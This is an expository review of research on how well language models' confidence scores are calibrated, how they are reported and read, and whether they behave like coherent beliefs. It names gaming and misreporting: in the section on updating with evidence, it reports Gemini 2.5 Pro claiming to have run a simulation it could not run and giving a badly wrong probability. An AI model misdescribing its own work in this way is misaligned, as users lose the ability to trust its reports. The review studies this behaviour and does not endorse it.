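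Dixon also built regions meant to contain the exact probabilities 90% of the time, and they did in 94% of new cases for one model and 90% for the other. When the prompt was paraphrased, the result stayed within a preset margin in 94% and 100% of trials for the two models, but moving the evidence ahead of the definitions reduced this to 71% and 81%. The method requires reference probabilities, which a simulation supplies but most legal or medical questions lack.

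Zollo and colleagues offer a correction that needs neither reference probabilities nor graded answers. The engineer generates two responses to each of several hundred questions and records whether they agree. Software then fits a non-decreasing function from token probability to the chance of agreement. In use, the system generates only one response and applies the function to its token probability. The correction reduced the average ECE from 0.197 to 0.069. AUROC stayed at about 0.65 because the conversion hardly changes the order of the scores. Since the function predicts agreement, the corrected score also fails to detect errors that the model repeats.

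Developers can also train a token probability to measure correctness. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reserves two special tokens and uses their relative probability as the confidence score. During training, rewards improve the model's answers while a separate objective trains the score to match whether those answers are right. The method had the best accuracy and calibration of those compared in mathematics and programming. It avoids the mismatch between words and events because the reserved tokens have no other use.

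### New domains, long texts and single cases

Calibration on one dataset is weak evidence of calibration on another. When Zollo and colleagues fitted their correction on one set of mathematics problems and applied it to another, the ECE was 0.140, worse than the 0.101 of the uncorrected token probabilities. When they fitted it on one set of factual questions and applied it to another, the ECE fell from 0.290 to 0.180, which is still large.

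Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out, as in the earlier example of film and tax questions. Post-trained models that reason step by step were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2, so a test that mixed the two could make them look well calibrated.

Most calibration tests end after a short answer. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) examines longer texts by comparing a model's log loss on human text with the entropy of the text it generates. The two should match, because the entropy is the loss the model would have if its probabilities were correct. In base models, the entropy was higher than the log loss, and the gap grew as the text got longer. Cao and colleagues think this happens because the model occasionally samples a rare token, which puts it in an unfamiliar context and makes further errors more likely.

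Larger models were hardly better at this on ordinary text. The authors estimate that reducing the gap tenfold could take ten billion times as much data. Instruction tuning lowers the entropy, making it too low in the largest models. A token probability near the end of a long report may therefore mean something different from the same probability in the first line.

Even perfect calibration on the right kind of question wouldn't establish how much to trust a particular answer because, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress, calibration is a property of a population of answers. For example, a tax lawyer who notices that a question depends on a law passed last month has good reason to trust the answer less than its score suggests.

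## Measurements of stated confidence, and how people read it

A user who asks a chatbot about tax law normally sees only the answer and whatever confidence the chatbot expresses in it. Suppose 60% of its tax answers are right, but users trust them as if 95% were. This mismatch could have arisen in three places.

| Failure | What happens in the example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Poor estimate | Nothing in the model's computation distinguishes these answers from ones that are right 95% of the time | Better knowledge, or a check from outside the model |
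| Poor report of a good estimate | The model's repeated answers disagree, which shows the doubt, but it writes "95%" | Training the model to report accurately |
| Good report, misread | The model writes that it is only fairly sure, and users trust it anyway | Different wording |

A calibration test of the written number can't show whether the model's estimate is poor or the number misreports that estimate, because the number is 35 points too high in both cases. Distinguishing the two requires comparing the number with other scores from the same model.

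### Asking for a number

The simplest method is to ask for an answer and a probability in one prompt. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) introduced a popular version, which tells the model to give one guess, followed by a number between 0 and 1 for how likely that guess is to be right. Other prompts ask for the confidence in a separate step, for reasoning before the number, for several guesses with a probability each, or for a word such as "low" or "high". Software extracts the number from the reply, and researchers score it like any other confidence measure.

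The prompt affects how reliable stated confidence is. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, compared several prompts for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA. A plain request for a whole number from 0 to 10 gave an ECE of 0.35 and an AUROC of 0.59. Asking for reasoning improved these to 0.31 and 0.64, and asking for several guesses improved them to 0.16 and 0.67. Sampled agreement did better than any of the prompts, with an ECE of 0.11 and an AUROC of 0.82.

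Without special training, models nearly always state high confidence. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 stated their confidence in multiples of five above 80%, whether or not their answers were right. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, average stated confidence across 12 models was 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones. Subtracting a fixed amount from stated confidence could correct the average but wouldn't help identify wrong answers.

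Recent small reasoning models have the same problem as those older models. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses to each of a large set of mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B for *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and the values clustered at a few high numbers even when the answers were wrong.

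### Is stated confidence better than token probability?

Researchers have disagreed about how reliable a language model's stated confidence is. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained GPT-3 to state confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions that would match its measured accuracy. Tian and colleagues then reported that models trained on human feedback didn't need this training, because their stated confidence was already better calibrated than their conditional probabilities. Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found that models were overconfident when they stated their confidence, and that agreement among sampled answers worked better. Ni and colleagues (2024) found that token probabilities were better for less common questions.

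These papers did not all compare the same things. Kim and Kang, who reviewed twelve such comparisons, point out that Tian and colleagues couldn't get token probabilities from some of the models they tested, so they estimated an answer's probability from ten samples. The results from Tian and colleagues and from Xiong and colleagues therefore both concern repeated sampling, yet they point in opposite directions. Ni and colleagues used token probabilities, but took them from a prompt that also asked the model how certain it was.

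Kim and Kang's own experiment shows how much such choices matter. As described earlier, changing only the text before a fixed answer reversed which score had the higher average AUROC. The better score changed in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, counting only changes too large to be noise. The token probabilities ranked answers better after the original prompt in all 20.

The better score by ECE also changed in 8 settings, but in no consistent direction. The average token score was much lower after the bare question (0.149) than after the original prompt (0.732). If a model gets 70% of its answers right, 0.149 is 55 points too low and 0.732 is 3 points too high. If it gets 30% right, 0.149 is 15 points too low and 0.732 is 43 points too high. Switching from the bare question to the original prompt can therefore improve calibration on easy questions and worsen it on hard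 ones.

Kim and Kang added the differences between the prompts one at a time and found that most of the shift came from an instruction about format rather than from the request for a probability.

| Text before the answer | AUROC of stated confidence minus AUROC of token probability |
|---|---|
| Bare question, ending in "Answer:" | +0.134 |
| The same, with "Answer:" moved into the model's reply | +0.153 |
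| Instruction to give only a short guess | −0.019 |
| Full prompt asking for a guess and a probability | −0.055 |

A likely reason is that a model without the instruction tends to start with a full sentence. A bare "David Fincher" then has a low token probability because of its form, which has little to do with whether it is right. Results for multiple-choice questions fit this explanation. Even the prompt without a confidence request told the model to reply with one letter on those questions, and the same score always had the better AUROC.

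Overseers should test a confidence score under the exact prompt that the system will use. Kim and Kang fitted a correction to token probabilities under one prompt and applied it under another. In all 20 settings, it did worse than a correction fitted under the second prompt.

Kim and Kang also tested stated confidence by inserting an answer of their choice into the model's reply and letting the model write only the probability. On TriviaQA, the dataset's preferred form of a right answer received 11 points more confidence than another accepted form. Across all the datasets, a right answer received only 6 points more than a wrong answer from another model, and in 22% of pairs it received less. When a model had answered a question wrong, it gave its own answer about as much confidence as the right one.

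Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite a finding that chat models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it. This is a reason for caution when using one model's stated confidence to check another model's answers.

Kim and Kang tested short answers without reasoning, mostly from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The shift was at least as large in four bigger models, the largest of which had 72 billion parameters.

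### Rewarding accurate confidence

Ordinary reward training gives a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence it states. The obvious remedy is to grade the confidence as well. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score from the usual reward. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

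R = c − (q − c)²

For an answer with a chance p of being right, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + p(1 − p), so the expected reward is

p − (p − q)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (p − q)²

The expected reward is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by reporting its confidence honestly. The expected reward for an honest report is p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

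Both parts of the reward are necessary. Under the Brier score alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, can still favor such an answer over the model's best one even when added to the reward for correctness, because its penalties have no upper limit. The table gives the expected rewards when the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right.

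| Reward | Best answer, stated at 60% | Best answer, stated at 100% | Deliberately wrong answer, stated at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Brier score only | −0.24 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | −0.07 | −∞ | 0 |

Bani-Harouni and colleagues use the logarithmic score but avoid this problem by having the model write its answer first, then holding that answer fixed and training only the confidence. They also cap the penalty so that it stays finite.

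Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some necessary paragraphs from many questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA. Both teams then tested their models on other kinds of questions without further training. For Damani and colleagues, "before" in the table means the same base model after ordinary reward training, while for Bani-Harouni and colleagues it means the model before calibration training.

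| Study | Test questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | HotpotQA (used in training) | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Damani and colleagues | Six other datasets | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues | TriviaQA (used in training) | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues | MedQA (medicine) | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
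| Bani-Harouni and colleagues | CommonsenseQA | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

Calibration became nearly perfect on the training datasets, with almost no loss of accuracy. It improved less on other datasets and did not improve on CommonsenseQA. An ECE of 0.21 is still too large to treat a stated 80% as an 80% chance of being correct. The gains in AUROC are arguably more useful, since a stated confidence with an AUROC of 0.50 is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

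Damani and colleagues also had their model write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Without the analysis, the ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the model trained with an ordinary reward reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The reward therefore produced most of the improvement, and telling a model to think about its uncertainty did little on its own. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

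Training can also change which score is best. Before training, stated confidence on TriviaQA had a much lower AUROC than token probability (0.78) or sampled agreement (0.82). After training, stated confidence beat both, and it adds only a few tokens to each answer. On HotpotQA, however, the token probability of the final answer still ranked answers slightly better than the trained confidence (0.72 to 0.69), although it was very badly calibrated.

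### Why the numbers stay bunched together

Wang and colleagues identify a limit to this kind of training. Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model writes, so if a model almost always states 95% confidence, training rarely reinforces an answer of 30%, even when that answer would earn more reward.

In their analysis, a model chooses among a fixed list of confidence values, and training adjusts the logit of each. The update for value i is

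πᵢ × (uᵢ − J)

where πᵢ is the probability that the model writes that value, uᵢ is the expected reward for writing it, and J is the model's current average reward. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model chooses between writing 95% and 30%. Under the Brier score, the expected rewards are −0.63 and −0.21. If the model writes 30% half the time, the update in its favour is about 0.106. If it writes 30% only once in a hundred times, the update is about 0.004, or 25 times smaller. Training is therefore slowest for the models that most need correcting.

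In one paper, Qwen3-8B was trained with Damani and colleagues' reward, and its ECE fell during training but its AUROC didn't rise. On a hard set of mathematics problems, the trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The paper's benchmark results are more favourable to the reward, since the trained model's AUROC in mathematics was 0.82, compared with 0.72 for the original model.

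To fix this, they train the model to use the whole range of confidence values before reinforcement learning begins. They sample 50 responses to each question and set each response's target confidence halfway between the share of the 50 that are right and the response's own grade, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the target is 0.8 for the right responses and 0.3 for the wrong ones, so the average target across all 50 is still 0.6. They then train on equal numbers of examples for each target value. The model learns to state low confidence in its wrong responses without learning to imitate their reasoning.

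Adding this stage before training with Damani and colleagues' reward reduced the average ECE from 0.14 to 0.09 on eight sets of problems in mathematics, the subject of the training. On eight sets of other questions, ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.18, but AUROC rose only from 0.69 to 0.71. Results for four other reward methods were similar, with an ECE of 0.17 to 0.19 on the other questions. Better exploration thus improves the calibration of stated confidence in new domains, but does much less to improve how well that confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

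### Poor reports and poor estimates

Some of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's original overconfidence arose because its stated confidence left out information about its errors that its computation contained. Before training, its token probabilities and the agreement among its sampled answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well on TriviaQA, while the confidence numbers it wrote hardly did. A probe trained on the model's internal activations reached an AUROC of 0.82, the same as sampled agreement.

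Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) looked for this directly in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*. For a stated confidence q, their reward is 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is algebraically the same as Damani and colleagues' reward. Training reduced ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers with a stated confidence above 0.7 fell from 89% to 4%. They also examined the network's internal state at the point where it writes the confidence. Before training, right and wrong answers both led to high digits in the final layers. After training, many wrong answers led to low digits instead, while the internal representations stayed largely the same. They conclude that training sharpens a signal the pretrained model already had.

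That interpretation is plausible, but graded answers can also teach a model something new, such as which topics it tends to get wrong. Results in new domains suggest that this happens to some extent. When Bani-Harouni and colleagues applied their TriviaQA probe to medical questions, its AUROC fell to 0.55, so much of what it had learned was specific to trivia. The trained model's stated confidence was better, at 0.66, but still weak. To find out whether the problem is the model's estimate or how it reports that estimate, an engineer could sample repeated answers to the medical questions or train a new probe on graded ones. If either method separates right answers from wrong ones much better, the model has a usable signal and is reporting it badly. If neither does, the estimate itself is probably poor, and rewarding honest reports won't fix it.

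Poor confidence estimates probably limit every current method. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviewed published results and found that AUROC on realistic factual questions mostly lies between 0.70 and 0.85, whatever the model or method. In the paper's example, a system with a well-calibrated score that reduced its error rate from 25% to 5% by discarding doubtful answers would also have to discard more than half of its right answers.

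It is hard to tell how far leading commercial models have moved beyond this, because their developers rarely publish calibration results. The abstention test by Kalai and colleagues is indirect evidence that the four leading models in it misjudged their chances, since all four answered too often when wrong answers were heavily penalized. Small open models have been measured directly. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B, before any calibration training, had an ECE of 0.34 and an AUROC of 0.72 in mathematics, and an ECE of 0.47 and an AUROC of 0.66 on other questions.

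### How readers judge confidence

An accurate confidence signal inside a model doesn't help readers if the text doesn't convey it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of that signal reaches readers. They gave 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, along with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The participants never saw the model's confidence, which the researchers took from the token probability of the answer letter or, for trivia, from P(True).

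Some participants saw the model's default explanations. Others saw explanations it had been instructed to write as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of its actual confidence. To estimate the effect of honest wording, the researchers kept only the ratings of explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, they counted "not sure" as a match up to a confidence of 0.65 and "sure" as a match above 0.75.

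| Model | Measure | Model's own confidence | Readers, default explanation | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | ECE | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| | AUROC | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | ECE | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| | AUROC | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | ECE | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| | AUROC | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

With the default explanations, readers overestimated the models' accuracy and were only slightly better than chance at spotting errors. Part of the overestimation may come from the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many on which the model was unsure, so GPT-4o got 63% right, compared with 85% in the larger set they drew from. Readers who expected its usual accuracy would have seemed overconfident. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why readers' estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones so much less well than the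 model's own confidence did.

Most of that gap seems to come from how models express confidence rather than how people read it. When the text did express doubt, people trusted "somewhat sure" more than "not sure", and "sure" more than either. Matching the wording to the model's confidence closed over half of the AUROC gap for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and about a third for PaLM 2.

The improvement is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same ratings they used to measure it. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, readers' AUROC was 0.65, still above the 0.59 for default explanations. Nobody in the experiment used a system whose wording consistently matched its confidence, so it is unknown whether people would learn to rely on such wording over time. Because the explanations expressed confidence in phrases, the study also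 doesn't show how people would interpret a written "75%".

The effect of length is a clearer case of misreading. Explanations ranged from a single sentence of about nine words to, for GPT-3.5, a typical length of 115 words. People trusted an answer more when its explanation was longer, even when the explanation expressed the same degree of certainty. The extra text didn't help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones, since their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence. People can therefore trust a model too much because it writes more, even if it reports its uncertainty accurately.

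Matching the wording to the model's confidence led to better judgments of confidence but not to better answers, because most participants didn't know enough about the subject to correct an answer they doubted. On the multiple-choice questions, participants answered after seeing the model's answer, and 82% of the time they chose the same one. When they chose differently, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

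## Experiments on whether the numbers behave like beliefs

If a model's numbers are degrees of belief, they should be consistent with one another and affect what the model does. Researchers test consistency by asking logically related questions and comparing the answers. They test the effect on behavior by altering the model's internal state or its written reasoning, then checking whether it answers, abstains or asks for help.

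### Dutch books and the accuracy argument

Suppose someone thinks $0.60 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if A happens, and $0.55 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if A doesn't happen. If they buy both for $1.15, they lose $0.15 whatever happens, because exactly one ticket pays out. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. If the two prices added up to less than $1, the person would lose by selling both tickets. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that prices for a finite set of events allow a Dutch book exactly when no probability distribution fits them. Prices that fit some distribution are called coherent.

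A Dutch book against a language model shows that its probabilities contradict each other, even though the model has no money to lose. Joyce's accuracy argument, described earlier, reaches the same conclusion without bets. For example, the coherent pair 0.525 and 0.475 has a smaller total squared error than 0.60 and 0.55 whether or not A happens. Li, He and Li (2026) note in *Beyond Calibration* that, under proper scoring rules generally, an incoherent forecast has a worse score than some coherent one whatever happens.

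Coherence is still a weak requirement, because an absurd forecast can be coherent. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

### Forecasts of stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including recent ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, on 100 stock-date pairs. Each prompt listed the stock's last 60 daily returns without naming the company. The next day's return could be a large fall, a small fall, a small rise or a large rise, where "large" means at least about one standard deviation. These four ranges combine into 14 events, such as "a small fall or a small rise". The researchers asked about each event in a separate session, because in practice such questions often come from different users.

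They then used a linear program, a standard method for maximizing a quantity under linear constraints, to find the set of bets with the largest guaranteed profit:

profit = max over b of [ min over outcomes ω of Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢ(ω) − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, and bᵢ is the stake on that event, which is negative for a bet against it. Mᵢ(ω) is 1 if the event happens in outcome ω and 0 if it doesn't. The limit on total stakes keeps the profit finite. For the tickets priced at 0.60 and 0.55, the best strategy is to stake half a unit against each, which guarantees a profit of 0.075. This is also how far each price has to move to reach the coherent pair 0.525 and 0.475. The largest guaranteed profit always equals the smallest maximum change in any single price that would make the whole set coherent.

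In one of the worse cases, a model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to "a small fall or a small rise". The first two add up to only 0.7833, so someone who stakes a third of a unit on each of the two ranges, and a third against the combined event, is sure to gain 0.011 at these odds.

The average profit was 0.002 for the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, and 0.199 for the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. On average, then, GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts needed to move by at most 0.2 percentage points to become coherent, while some of Mistral's had to move by 20. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate (the rank correlation was 0.91). Because the measure doesn't require knowing what happened, Andrews and Sarkar could also apply it to forecasts of returns two, five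 and ten years ahead. GPT-OSS-120B was less coherent on these, with average profits of 0.007 to 0.008.

Richer logical relationships made the forecasts worse. When the researchers added events that linked two stocks, such as a large rise in both, the average profit rose by 0.0024. Part of that increase could have come from asking more questions, since adding events to a set can raise the maximum profit but never lower it. The researchers therefore compared sets of eight events that differed only in how closely the events were related. In the more closely linked sets, some of the joint events made up a single event, so their probabilities had to add up to that event's probability. Profits were higher in the more closely linked sets, by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days.

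Irrelevant details had a larger effect. The researchers inserted short notes from the person requesting the forecast, saying, for example, that they had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of the notes significantly increased incoherence, in some cases about tenfold. The largest increases came from notes that the requester felt optimistic or had a gut feeling of 70%. A model could reasonably treat optimism as weak evidence about the stock, but to stay coherent it would have to lower the probability of a fall by as much as it raised the probability of a rise.

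GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time, so the incoherence was not mainly random noise, and averaging the runs reduced it only a little. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt removed nearly all of it. These follow-up experiments used one model and only stock returns, so the effect sizes may differ for other models or kinds of events.

### Renamed events, nested events and complements

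Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, ran simpler tests on questions about politics, technology and the economy. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B for the probabilities of an event and its complement, of events where one includes another, and of the same event described in two ways. The table gives examples from Gemini 2.5 Pro and the guaranteed loss for someone who trades one $1 ticket on each question at the model's prices.

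| Test | Question | Answer | Related question | Answer | Guaranteed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complement | Will China blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026? | 35% | Will it not? | 88% | $0.23 |
| Nested events | Will Russia control at least 70% of Donbas at the end of October 2026? | 60% | At least 75%? | 80% | At least $0.20 |
| Renamed event | Will direct conflict between India and Pakistan cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027? | 3% | Will the death toll reach four figures? | 10% | $0.07 |

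When each question had its own chat, the answers contradicted each other in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and test. When the questions followed one another in the same chat, Gemini's answers contradicted each other in 3 of the 30 scenarios and Gemma's in one.

The rates for separate chats probably overstate the problem somewhat. Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation, however small, and sampled at temperature 0.7, so even two answers to the same question could differ. In at least one pair, they also treated courts "blocking" postal voting restrictions as equivalent to "striking down" the restrictions, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. Still, sampling noise and loose wording can't easily explain a 20-point error on the share of Donbas.

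Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but lack a persistent representation shared between conversations. In a single chat, the model can subtract its earlier answer of 35% from 100%, which doesn't require a stable estimate. It can't do this in separate chats, so they are a better test of whether the weights store one credence that the model reports each time. Overseers can get more consistent numbers by asking related questions together, but that consistency isn't evidence that the first answer was right.

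### Different readings of one model

The contradictions also depend on how researchers extract the probabilities. Li and colleagues used 160 short texts, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applied. For example, a hypothesis could follow from a text, contradict it or do neither. They asked each model whether the label was X and, in a separate request, whether it was not X. For the open model Qwen3.8-27B, they compared the probabilities the model stated with its first-token probabilities for "yes" and "no", rescaled to add up to 1. For one-word answers, this rescaling is essentially Hofweber and colleagues' formula for a credence. Li and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text and was trained by its developer to make calibrated decisions.

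| Score | Average of P(X) + P(not X) | Average distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, first token | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated | 1.05 | 0.12 |
| Jev | 1.05 | 0.06 |

In 196 of the 480 pairs, Qwen's first-token probability was below 50% for both a statement and its negation. A system that accepted only claims above 50% would have rejected both. These errors were about as large when Qwen's confidence in the label was high as when it was low, whereas Jev's errors were concentrated in low-confidence cases.

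The two measurements of Qwen's confidence erred in opposite directions, so part of the incoherence must come from the method of measurement rather than from any underlying belief. This is a problem for the proposal to define a credence as the share of assent. If that share measured the model's credence exactly, its credences in a statement and its negation would usually add up to less than 1, yet its written answers tend to total slightly more than 1.

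People are incoherent too. Li and colleagues describe support theory, a psychological account of human judgment in which people's probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to about 1, but those for three or more alternatives add up to more than 1. Jev showed a similar pattern, with an average total of 1.14 for the three labels. Qwen's first-token probabilities totaled only 0.71 on average.

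Incoherence therefore counts against ideal credences, which obey the laws of probability exactly, but not against belief-like states, since people's beliefs can be incoherent too. The size of the error still matters. If the numbers need to change by only 0.2 percentage points to become coherent, they are credences for most practical purposes. A method that classifies both a statement and its negation as false in 41% of cases is a poor measure of belief, even if the model does have beliefs.

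### Changing the numbers when evidence arrives

A coherent forecaster's current estimate should also equal the average of the estimates it expects to have later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to a patient having a disease and a 50% probability to a test being positive. Its probability of disease would rise to 90% after a positive result and fall to 50% after a negative one. The average later estimate is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%, which is inconsistent with the current estimate of 60%.

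This too allows a Dutch book. Before the test, someone buys a $1 ticket on the disease from the model for $0.60. They also sell the model a ticket that pays $0.40 if the test is positive, for its fair price of $0.20. After the test, they sell the first ticket back for $0.90 if the result is positive or $0.50 if it is negative, which gains them $0.30 or loses them $0.10 on that ticket. Counting both tickets, they gain $0.10 whatever the result.

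Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, studied such failures in statistical and machine-learning models that choose which data to collect next. Several rules for making this choice are equivalent if the model is coherent, but for every approximate model they studied, the rules selected different data in a substantial share of cases. How much harm these disagreements did depended mainly on the accuracy of the predictions, so they call incoherence "a warning rather than a verdict". Their experiments didn't focus on chatbots, but the advice seems sensible for chatbots too. A contradiction shows that at least one number is wrong, but not which one or whether it would change a decision.

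To test how language models update, Filbry and colleagues invented proteins with known statistical properties, so that Bayes' rule gave an exact answer. In one example, the correct probability for the most likely protein was 0.967. Gemma 4 31B gave it 0.643 with reasoning off and 0.967 with reasoning on.

In a harder version, the answer required a simulation. Without access to software, Gemini 2.5 Pro described running one anyway and assigned a probability of 85% to a protein whose correct probability was 26%. When it could write and run code, it assigned 27%.

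Capable models can thus produce coherent posteriors when the prompt supplies all the probabilities and they have room to calculate. A statistics program can do the same, so this is better evidence of skill with probabilities than of belief. It is also weak evidence about questions such as who directed *Fight Club*, where no prompt specifies how strongly each piece of evidence bears on the answer.

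### Confidence and abstention

Coherent numbers might still have no influence on what a model does. The standard of use, one of Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards for belief, requires that altering the internal state changes the output as a change of belief would. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) ran a four-phase experiment to look for such an influence on whether models answer or abstain, reported in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*.

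In the first phase, before models could abstain, they answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The researchers recorded the token probability of the chosen option, corrected by temperature scaling. In a separate request during this phase, they showed each model its own answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-level scale.

In the second phase, models received the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, more often when its earlier token-based confidence was low. It was as likely to abstain as to answer when that confidence was about 77%. Confidence predicted abstention far better than did the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant information in outside sources.

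In the third phase, the researchers altered the internal state of Gemma 3 27B. They took questions that the model had answered correctly, and separated those where its best answer had a much higher probability than abstaining from those where the gap was small. They averaged the internal states for each group and added the difference between the averages to the model's internal state on new questions. Without any intervention, the abstention rate was 28.2%. Pushing the internal state towards high confidence reduced the rate to 7.0%, and pushing it the other way raised it to 66.5%.

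A statistical analysis attributed 67% of the effect to a shift in probability from abstaining to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how confidence led to abstention. Kumaran and colleagues regard this as direct evidence that confidence drives abstention.

The way they built the intervention weakens that conclusion. They selected the two groups of questions partly by the probability of abstaining, so the difference between the groups may contain a tendency to abstain as well as confidence. The analysis has a similar problem. Under greedy decoding, Gemma abstains exactly when the abstention option has the highest probability, so shifting probability from that option to the others reduces abstention almost by definition. A cleaner test would build the intervention from questions without an abstention option, then check whether it still changed abstention when the option was available.

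The intervention also had a much larger effect on how often Gemma answered than on how well it chose which questions to answer. When pushed towards low confidence, it answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59% of those right. When pushed towards high confidence, it answered 93% and got 54% of those right. The additional answers were right about half the time, so the questions it had been skipping were only slightly harder. This fits with its token-based confidence, which only weakly separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.62).

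In the fourth phase, the researchers instructed models to abstain if their confidence was below a given threshold. Both the threshold and the confidence measured in the first phase affected GPT-4o's decisions, but it didn't follow the instruction exactly. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46%. Gemma rarely abstained under the original prompt, so the researchers tested 20 rewordings. With 13 of them, it abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%, and the researchers used the one with the highest abstention rate.

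The stated confidence from the first phase provides evidence that doesn't depend on the intervention. In all four models, stated confidence and token-based confidence each helped predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for the other. The two scores were only moderately correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4. Stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, so a score can help predict a model's behaviour without being the best guide to whether the model is right.

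### Where stated confidence forms

A model that writes "80%" might work out the number only when asked for it, or it might retrieve an assessment it had already made of the answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) investigated this mainly in Gemma 3 27B, using trivia questions. The request for a confidence rating came after the answer in the prompts. Because the network processes text in order, its internal state at the line break directly after the answer can't depend on that request.

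Their experiments nevertheless found a confidence signal at the line break. Changing the model's internal state there raised or lowered the rating it later wrote. This effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25, while changing the state at the final position before the rating worked best in layers 30 to 35. Changing the state at the token right after the line break had no effect.

To check that the model's internal state at the line break stored confidence and not just the content of the answer, the researchers copied that state from one question to another. Copying from a low-confidence question lowered the confidence rating of a high-confidence one, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Copying between two questions with similar confidence had much less effect.

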